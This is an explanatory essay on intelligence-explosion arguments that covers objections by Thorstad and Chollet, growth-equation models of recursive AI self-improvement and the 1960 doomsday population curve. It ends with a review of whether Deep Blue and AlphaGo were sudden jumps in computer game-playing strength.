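That correction weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests, because recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is effort per unit rather than per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over the same period. So eighteen times the effort added millions of times as many transistors a year. Each doubling had become harder, but the effort per added transistor had fallen more than 100,000-fold.

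A better objection from Thorstad is that transistors are not units of intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad's main argument is that self-improvement would have to keep accelerating through many rounds, while most research gets harder as it goes on. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. AI might be better at research than people, but Thorstad argues that it would face the same increasing difficulty.

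He also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

But progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough. In a self-improvement loop, each advance in AI adds to the effort that goes into the next one. Drug research has no such loop, because a new heart drug does not do research. Researchers have tried to estimate whether effort or difficulty grows faster in work on AI software.

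Growth must also level off eventually, but Thorstad does not show that it would do so near human level. Chalmers sees little reason to think humans are near the limit of possible intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached it. If growth levelled off only after a thousandfold gain, AI would still be far more intelligent than humans.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. In Thorstad's example, if nine-tenths of a computer program's work can become faster but the rest cannot, the whole program can run at most ten times as fast. Likewise, if AI did nine-tenths of a laboratory's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the laboratory would work ten times as fast.

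The size of the slow part of research matters more than whether one exists. A tenfold limit on the speed-up rules out infinite growth, but tenfold would still be fast enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. If half the work could not be sped up, however, research could at most double in speed.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in the underlying hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

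The choice of scale affects the answer here too. In chess and Go, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. Each extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a player whose rating rises at a constant rate has exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much faster a better system would do AI research, and the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on that speedup.

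### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued against the idea on different grounds in a 2017 essay. In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes intelligence as "situational" and a brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks our environment limits us more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation. If so, a machine that improved only its own "brain" would gain little.

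Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet disputes that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern, while our world is full of patterns. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, a predictor that considers every sequence equally likely still gives tails a 50% chance. A simple rule that learns from past tosses does far better with any biased coin, and a person can also spot a pattern such as repeating heads, tails, tails. Some methods are therefore more general than others in our world. For example, evolution prepared neither humans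 nor octopuses to walk on the Moon, but humans can do it.

Chollet also points to children who grow up without human contact and do not develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that nearly all children grow up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. Engineers might still be able to build such a mind. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, reached a level far above any human after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. The example is limited because Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer.

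Chollet is partly right, because problem-solving does depend on an environment. Yudkowsky says he knows of no major writer in the field who thinks otherwise. An AI doing research, for example, needs computing power for its experiments and data to learn from, and greater intelligence alone would supply neither.

Chollet also argues that scientific progress is roughly linear even though the effort put into it keeps growing. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to increase linearly for the same reason. One reply is that science has so far depended on human brains, which have hardly changed, while a self-improvement loop would improve the researchers themselves.

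That reply works only if the researchers improve fast enough. Suppose each equal step forward takes twice as much effort as the last. If each step made AI researchers 10% more productive, every step would take about 1.8 times as long as the one before, and progress would keep slowing. If each step made them three times as productive, every step would take two-thirds as long, and progress would keep accelerating. Chollet's observation is also hard to check because science has no agreed unit of progress.

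### One mind or many?

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom mostly describe individual machines. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, think it is "almost certainly wrong" to expect a single mind to improve itself to godlike intelligence (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, 2026). They argue that intelligence has always come from groups, and that the next explosion will come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents.

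Their historical evidence is a series of earlier "intelligence explosions". Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on earlier generations' knowledge. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not grasp what the accounts did for the wider economy.

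They also cite their own study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced something like an internal debate, in which different perspectives questioned and checked each other. The researchers prompted and amplified this kind of conversation, and concluded that it contributes to the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate. In related work, models rewarded only for correct answers began to debate this way more often.

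This tells us something about how the models reason, but it is weak evidence against Good's argument, because the debates took place inside single models. One machine could therefore contain the whole society. Yudkowsky had already told Chollet that it matters little whether we picture a hundred agents or one, as long as the whole behaves coherently and pursues goals.

A society of agents might improve faster than a single mind. Earlier explosions needed people to be born and educated, but the agents that Evans and colleagues describe copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. Chalmers notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already considered a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers.

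Evans and colleagues could still be right that progress will be gradual, but for a different reason. They expect people to remain part of these systems, in institutions where humans and AIs check one another. If a person must approve each important change, the loop can go no faster than people can review them. The paper doesn't show that companies or governments will keep those checks when a rival offers to remove them. It also gives no growth rates, so when Evans and colleagues say the intelligence explosion "is already here", they are using the term much more loosely than Chan and colleagues do.

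### Which premises need data

If people build a machine that designs AI better than they can, and better designs are still possible, that machine can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, as long as the successor is also a better designer. This gives a series of improving machines, but logic alone does not establish how far the series goes or how many years it takes.

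The AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 disagreed along similar lines. They accepted that recursive improvement was possible, but those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were chosen because they had written on the subject, so we cannot infer from the interviews what the field as a whole believes.

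To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure how much harder each improvement is than the last, and how much more research the improved AI can do. They would also need to know how much of the work AI cannot speed up, and whether systems that get better at designing AI also get better at other things. Even a small difference in these quantities can determine whether progress accelerates or fades. Tests of AI systems cannot show whether companies and governments would let the loop run.

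## When does a self-improvement loop run away?

Researchers who model self-improvement often reduce the loop to one equation, dA/dt = kA^p. Here A is the ability of the AI systems, dA/dt is how fast A rises, and k sets the time scale. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly ability affects the speed of further improvement. Doubling A raises that speed by 41% at p = 0.5, by 100% at p = 1, and by 183% at p = 1.5.

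### How the exponent decides the outcome

If A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, the percentage growth rate (the speed divided by A) is A^(p−1). At p = 1 this rate is constant, so A grows exponentially and reaches 7.4 after two years.

At p = 1.5 the growth rate is the square root of A. Each time A quadruples, its growth rate doubles, so the next quadrupling takes half as long. A takes one year to go from 1 to 4, another six months to reach 16 and another three months to reach 64. Infinitely many quadruplings fit into two years, so the curve reaches its finite-time singularity at two years. At p = 0.5 each quadrupling takes twice as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second four and the third eight.

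| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | singularity |

In the earlier example of Bostrom's formula, falling recalcitrance corresponds to p = 2 and rising recalcitrance to p = −1.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec was surprised by how little it takes to produce a singularity. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers and that computers produce the new knowledge, which together lead to a singularity. He called the first assumption "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but the singularity remained when he weakened it. It disappeared only when computing power rose no faster than in proportion to knowledge, the case p = 1.

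*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives the exact solution. Any exponent p above 1 eventually produces a singularity. With the starting values used here, p = 1 + 1/n puts it at year n, so it comes after ten years at p = 1.1 and after a century at p = 1.01.

This makes the equation hard to use for forecasting. After two years, A is 6.2 at p = 0.9, 7.4 at p = 1 and 9.3 at p = 1.1, and rough data on AI progress could easily fit all three. After ten years, A is 1,024 at p = 0.9, about 22,000 at p = 1 and infinite at p = 1.1.

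### Deriving the exponent from a model of research

The exponent need not be a guess. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research in 1995 that many models of AI self-improvement now borrow:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols represent two ways in which research yields less than expected.

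The first, λ, is at most 1 and accounts for duplication. Researchers who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

The second, β, is above zero and represents how ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same staff can sustain by 29%.

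With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress cannot stay exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to population growth, which technology had made possible.

AI changes the equation because it can supply L. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power they run on multiplied by their efficiency, and their efficiency is the quantity that the research improves. A now measures efficiency and appears in the equation twice. With computing power fixed, L^λ contributes a factor of A^λ, and the exponents add up:

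p = 1 + λ − β

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next one. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, p is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, all the doublings together take about 7.7 years. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. For AI software, estimates of λ and β have so far been too close to show which is larger.

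The derivation also treats AI research as a matter of head count. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In this model, the amount of labour grows without limit while the quality of each worker stays the same. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

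### Acceleration without a singularity

When a model raises A to a fixed power, acceleration that never stops always leads to a singularity. In Tadepalli's model, for example, both occur under the same conditions. Ord shows that this link depends on the form of the equation.

His main counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling of A. Growth is therefore super-exponential, but the doubling times shrink slowly, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, though it takes 83 of these fractions to pass 5 and more than 12,000 to pass 10. So A takes infinitely long to become infinite. If dA/dt were instead A raised to a power above 1, each doubling would take a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and A would become infinite in a finite time.

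A curve without a singularity can still be much steeper than a curve with one. Moravec solved a close relative of this equation, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), whose solution starts at 1 and reaches about 600 after two years and 194 million after three. At p = 1.1, A is only 35 after three years. The p = 1.1 curve stays below Moravec's until just before it becomes infinite at ten years, when Moravec's has reached a finite number with more than 9,500 digits.

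Ord describes one way that A log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows because they learn from each other, then total output is the number of researchers multiplied by their rising productivity. He admits that this holds only under narrow conditions, since a little duplicated work or a little more difficulty would bring growth back below A log A.

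Rising growth rates alone therefore don't prove that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would be about 310 times as large after a year. But Ord points out that it would still be finite at every date.

### Each round of improvement takes time

The equations so far also assume that improvement is continuous, as if a system became slightly better at research every instant and used the gain at once. Real improvement comes in steps, because a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are too short for most listeners to notice. In AI, one step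 may take months or years.

He calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time, and it changes the result. At p = 2, the continuous equation reaches its singularity after exactly one year. If the same system improves only once a year, each time by the square of its current ability, A goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the next four. A remains finite at every later date, because only a finite number of rounds have passed and each adds a finite amount.

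Generation time and doubling time are easy to confuse. In this example, A grows 43-fold in the fourth year, so it doubles about every ten weeks on average, and in the fifth year it doubles about every five weeks. The doubling time approaches zero, but each generation still takes a year and there is no singularity.

Under Ord's theorem, improvement in steps produces a singularity if and only if two conditions both hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before a fixed date, and the total gain from those rounds must exceed any limit.

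In the first of his two extreme illustrations, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years and a month. But the times have no finite total, so there is never a singularity. In the second, the times shrink very slightly faster, with the nth round taking 1/n^1.01 years, and the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. A takes about 64 years to rise by 100, yet there is a singularity shortly after year 100.

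Over the next decade, the first system is much more worrying than the second. The theorem shows whether a model reaches infinity, but gives little idea of how dangerous its growth is along the way.

### Solomonoff's doublings and a three-month floor

In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, the generation time does shrink to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simplified version, in which the AIs doing the research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so they work twice as fast and make the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years in total, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

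Solomonoff's original argument, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more careful. It assumes that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that a community twice as large would do it in two. AI computer scientists bought with new spending add to that community, so costs fall faster and further AI scientists become cheaper. The date of the singularity therefore depends on how much people spend. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human field, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

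Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity in his model. He wrote that an infinity in science usually shows that the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the weakest part of his model was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far depended on radically new inventions such as the transistor. He forecast instead that the AI research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case.

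Another weakness is that no real process can design and build computers in a microsecond. If each doubling takes at least three months, the outcome changes as follows.

| Year | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |

With the floor, computers at year 4 are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed then rises 16-fold every year. That is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Even with perfect data, an observer could not have told the two cases apart for the first 3.75 years.

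If AI progress kept pace with the computers, the slower case would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, because progress that used to take two years would take three months.

Ord thinks such a floor is very likely. Some loops are short. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but the gains are limited while the underlying model stays the same. Better methods for training a new model take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI could shorten both considerably without bringing either close to zero.

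Ord sketches what might happen instead. At first, human researchers produce exponential progress at the familiar pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, provided that each round still improves AI by the same percentage. Finally, the systems approach some upper limit and progress levels off. Only the super-exponential phase resembles the run-up to a singularity, and it could be brief. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would give some warning of that phase.

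### The population equation that ran out in 2026

The 1960 population model that Thorstad uses as a warning has had more than sixty years of testing against real data. Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published it in the journal *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at various dates between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted a curve to them:

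N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average, and the date was uncertain by five and a half years either way.

In the notation used above, the growth exponent is about 2, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people. Von Foerster and colleagues explained this by people's ability to communicate and cooperate, which may make a larger population better at overcoming the dangers of nature. In most other species, crowding makes individuals compete and slows growth. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a similar model that the economist Michael Kremer later based on the history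 of technology. It is a self-improvement loop with humans in the place of AI, in which more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and those people have more ideas again.

Each doubling in the equation takes about half the time left until doomsday, much as in Solomonoff's series. And for decades the forecast held up well. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. Then the two parted:

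| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The percentage growth rate had peaked much earlier, at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s, and then fallen because people chose to have fewer children. The total population stayed close to the curve for another thirty years because it had been running ahead of it, so a researcher who watched only the total would have noticed the curve's failure a generation late.

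*End of the world in 2026?* faults the equation for leaving out the limits on natural resources. Those limits explain why the growth had to stop eventually, but less well why it slowed when it did, since birth rates fell first in the richer countries, where food was plentiful. Better technology no longer led to more people. Sandberg reports a suggestion by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen that people switched to having fewer children and investing more in each. Advances in technology could then continue to drive further advances, even though the population no longer grew with them.

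Even without that change, the singularity could not have happened, because human reproduction has a minimum generation time. Under the equation, the population would have had to grow by about 14% a year in 2020. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so each would have had to give birth about every twenty months. A year before doomsday, growth would have to reach 99% a year, or about four babies a year for each of these women.

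The equation also fails for the distant past, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated this themselves, for fun, and concluded that extrapolating too far would lead to inconsistencies. Von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite either. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, he used the equation to get attention, and his paper ends with a call for population control.

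The population loop failed because people had fewer children as they became richer. A loop of AI research might not fail for the same reason, since a company with more money can buy more computers. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity by cutting the supply of new researchers, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers directly. This would replace the link between wealth and population growth that broke in the 1960s, though the time needed to build and train AI systems would still limit the loop's speed.

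### What an infinity in the model tells us

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model with a singularity can describe some stretch of history accurately and then fail. The population equation stayed accurate for over thirty years after its publication. Biologists similarly use exponential growth to describe bacteria in the first hours of an experiment, though it too leads to absurd results if it continues for long enough. Sandberg complains that the name "singularity" has led some people to assume that the whole idea depends on infinity and to dismiss it as physically impossible.

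Some economists have gone further and excluded such models in advance. They require that in any plausible model, knowledge never reaches infinity at a finite future date and never starts from zero at a finite past date. An exponent above 1 breaks the first rule, and an exponent below 1 breaks the second. At p = 0.5, for example, the curve worked out above passes through zero two years before the start. That leaves only p = 1, so the economists conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg replies that there is no reason to require a simple model to hold for all time. The economists' conclusion follows from their two rules, without any evidence about how research works.

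The model must break down before the singularity date, as something the equation leaves out becomes important. This could be a shortage of chips, a minimum training time, a limit on ability or a decision to stop. The equation doesn't show which it will be, or how far A will have risen by then.

Measurements over a short period also can't settle whether a singularity lies ahead. Improvement might accelerate for a while and then slow down, or the reverse, and Ord shows that the outcome depends on the whole future course of the curve. He argues that finding an exponent above 1 over some range is still evidence for an explosion, but limited evidence unless there is independent reason to think the exponent stays the same.

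Finally, an infinity can come from the choice of measure. If an AI system fails at 4% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, and is infinite after four years. The curve does have a finite-time singularity, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks. It may still be unable to do anything harder, and it may not have made AI research any faster.

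## Were the computer victories at chess and Go sudden jumps?

Chess and Go are good places to look for a sudden jump because people have rated the strength of players and programs in both games for decades. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. The ratings show how quickly programs had become strong enough to win these matches.

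### How steady progress leads to a sudden victory

Elo ratings predict results with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%.

Suppose a program starts 200 rating points behind the champion and gains 50 a year, while the champion's rating stays the same. The last column below shows the program's chance of winning a 25-game match with no draws.

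| Year | Rating gap | Expected score | Chance of winning the match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −200 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 2 | −100 | 36% | 7% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | +100 | 64% | 93% |
| 8 | +200 | 76% | 99.8% |

The program's expected score takes eight years to rise from 24% to 76%, but its chance of winning the match rises from 7% to 93% in four years. On the day it first beats the champion, it is about a seventh of a rating point stronger than it was the day before.

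### Deep Blue and the chess trend

The first complete chess program, in 1957, played at about 800 points, the level of a human beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes this figure from a graph by Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. For later years, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects estimates that programs gained about 40 points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s, and 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007.

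Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2,800. If Deep Blue was roughly his equal, computers had gained 2,000 points in forty years, or 50 a year. That would put Deep Blue almost exactly on the long-run trend.

Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov don't give a much more precise estimate of its strength. In February 1996, an earlier version won the first game, but Kasparov won three of the others and drew two (Internet Chess Club, 2025). IBM then upgraded the machine, and it won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½.

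By the Elo formula, the first result corresponds to a deficit of 120 points and the second to a lead of 58. That would be a gain of almost 180 points in fifteen months, about three times the usual pace. But six games are too few to measure such a gain. Half the games in the rematch were draws, and at that rate luck alone typically shifts a six-game score by the equivalent of about 100 points. The rematch was tied before the final game, so the computer's 1997 victory depended on that one game.

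AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, since it does not treat the victory as proof that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. It bases that date on ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, while Kasparov's rating was 2,851. By July 2020 the top program's rating was about 650 points higher than Rybka's had been.

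AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no discontinuity worth ten or more years of progress in the SSDF ratings between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what appears to be the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) relies mostly on the same SSDF ratings, so it is not an independent check.

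These findings do not cover Deep Blue, which ran on custom chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. It played at a level that programs on ordinary computers reached about nine years later. But this lead was over cheaper machines, and specialized chess computers had been ahead of ordinary ones for years. Deep Thought, which members of the same team had built, beat a grandmaster in 1988.

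### How much did faster computers help?

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and a faster computer can look further. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against one another to isolate the effect of speed. According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, each extra level of search added about 200 rating points when the program was rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above that.

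One more level required a computer about six times as fast. At 200 points per level, each doubling of speed adds about 77 points. If computers doubled in speed every two years, faster hardware alone would add about 39 points a year, which is most of the historical gain.

At higher ratings, where extra speed helped less, software must have contributed more. On equivalent hardware, the best program of 2013 was about 250 points stronger than the best of early 2006. Much of that gain came in 2008, when Rybka 3 appeared. The SSDF moved to faster computers at about the same time, which raised ratings by 120 points on average, but there was also a large jump on two other rating lists whose hardware had not changed.

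Elo ratings may also have a ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) cites research by the computer scientist Ken Regan that puts perfect chess at around 3,600 points. It puts AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, at perhaps 3,500. If both figures are right, only two years of progress at the usual rate remained, so no later program could have made a ten-year jump in Elo.

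The result of a match against the world chess champion changed suddenly in 1997, when a computer won, but chess programs kept improving at about their usual rate. The clearest jump in their strength came in 2008, when they were already better than any human and few people outside chess were paying attention.

### Go programs before AlphaGo

Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong amateurs. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from 1 to 9. A weaker player can receive handicap stones, which are extra pieces on the board at the start, and each amateur rank of difference is worth roughly one stone.

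In 1997 a Go program with an 11-stone handicap beat two of three trainee professionals. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, converts this result to about 6 kyu, the level of an ordinary club player. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* finds that programs improved by around one stone a year on several measures, though unevenly. In one long-running challenge, the handicap programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but did not fall during another three years.

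The program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap in 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AlphaGo*. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan on KGS, an online Go server. The best programs were therefore strong amateurs, but none had beaten a professional in an even game on a full-sized board.

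### How AlphaGo worked

A Go player often has 200 or more legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.6 billion sequences. It is also hard to judge who is winning halfway through a game. The best earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing many partly random games from that point and counting the wins.

AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, so the search could concentrate on promising ones. If the search considers only five moves at each turn, there are 625 four-move sequences instead of 1.6 billion. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, so AlphaGo did not have to play every game to the end.

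DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players on KGS. It then improved the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used games from this self-play to train the value network.

To choose a move during a match, AlphaGo followed a promising line of moves and evaluated the position at the end by combining the value network's estimate with the result of one quickly simulated game. It then updated its rating of every move along the line and chose another line to explore. After many thousands of repetitions, it played the move it had explored most.

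In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, but Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. Five months later a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

### Evidence for a jump in Go

Many experts were surprised. The president of the British Go Association called the victory over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". Rémi Coulom, who created Crazy Stone, had expected such a victory to take about another ten years.

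AlphaGo was also rated far above earlier programs. In DeepMind's tests, the version that played Fan was rated 3,144 and Crazy Stone about 1,930. With a gap of 1,200 points, the weaker program should win about one game in a thousand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo as evidence that AI progress can be abrupt. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as arguing that it contained very little new technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Researchers could trace most of its components to earlier systems, but playing strength did not rise smoothly across those systems.

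### How much of the jump did DeepMind buy?

The main argument against a jump in the technology is that DeepMind used far more hardware and staff on Go than anyone before it. Brundage (2016) made this case in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the day before the match with Lee. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and only Facebook's darkforest definitely used GPUs, up to 64. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while many rival programs had only one or two developers.

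DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. Its rating was about 2,200 with one GPU and well over 3,000 with the largest cluster, which had 280 GPUs. That increase in hardware is about eight doublings, so the result fits the older data in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, where each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 points in Go.

On this basis, hardware accounts for about 950 of the 1,200 points between AlphaGo and Crazy Stone, and better methods account for about 250. Brundage describes the one-GPU version as only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, but a program with a 250-point lead wins about four games in five.

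This division probably gives DeepMind's methods too little credit. Nobody had shown that Crazy Stone, which did not use GPUs, would have gained 950 points on the same cluster. A method that can make good use of more hardware is itself an advance. AlphaGo's networks also played at least as well as the best earlier programs when DeepMind switched off the tree search.

Brundage extended the relationship between hardware and strength to estimate how AlphaGo would perform against Lee. DeepMind's hardware tests had allowed two seconds per move, but the match would allow closer to five minutes. He projected a rating of around 3,500, about the same as Lee's, from extra hardware and thinking time alone. AlphaGo then won, but DeepMind had also improved the program since October, so the result does not confirm that computing power alone was enough.

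### Did anyone see it coming?

The evidence that experts expected a long wait is weaker than it seems, because nobody had surveyed them properly. About a year before the announcement, Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on game-playing AI, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. At a gathering of game AI experts around the same time, people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

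In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage reports that he was off by only one year. But progress slowed after 2011, so a forecaster who repeated the exercise in 2014 would probably have named a later date. AlphaGo could therefore have been a jump relative to the years just before it and still have arrived close to the date the older trend implied. Yamashita's single accurate forecast could also have been lucky.

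Brundage concludes that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, if the extra people, data and hardware behind it are ignored. He thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo departed from a trend that took those resources into account.

### How many years of progress was AlphaGo worth?

AI Impacts completed 21 case studies looking for discontinuities, but none was about Go. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts project list that lists Go AI, "adjusted for hardware", as a particularly important case to check.

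In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, published by AI Impacts, Grace (2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which she dates to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May of that year, and a version announced in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. She reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the newer one should win more than half.

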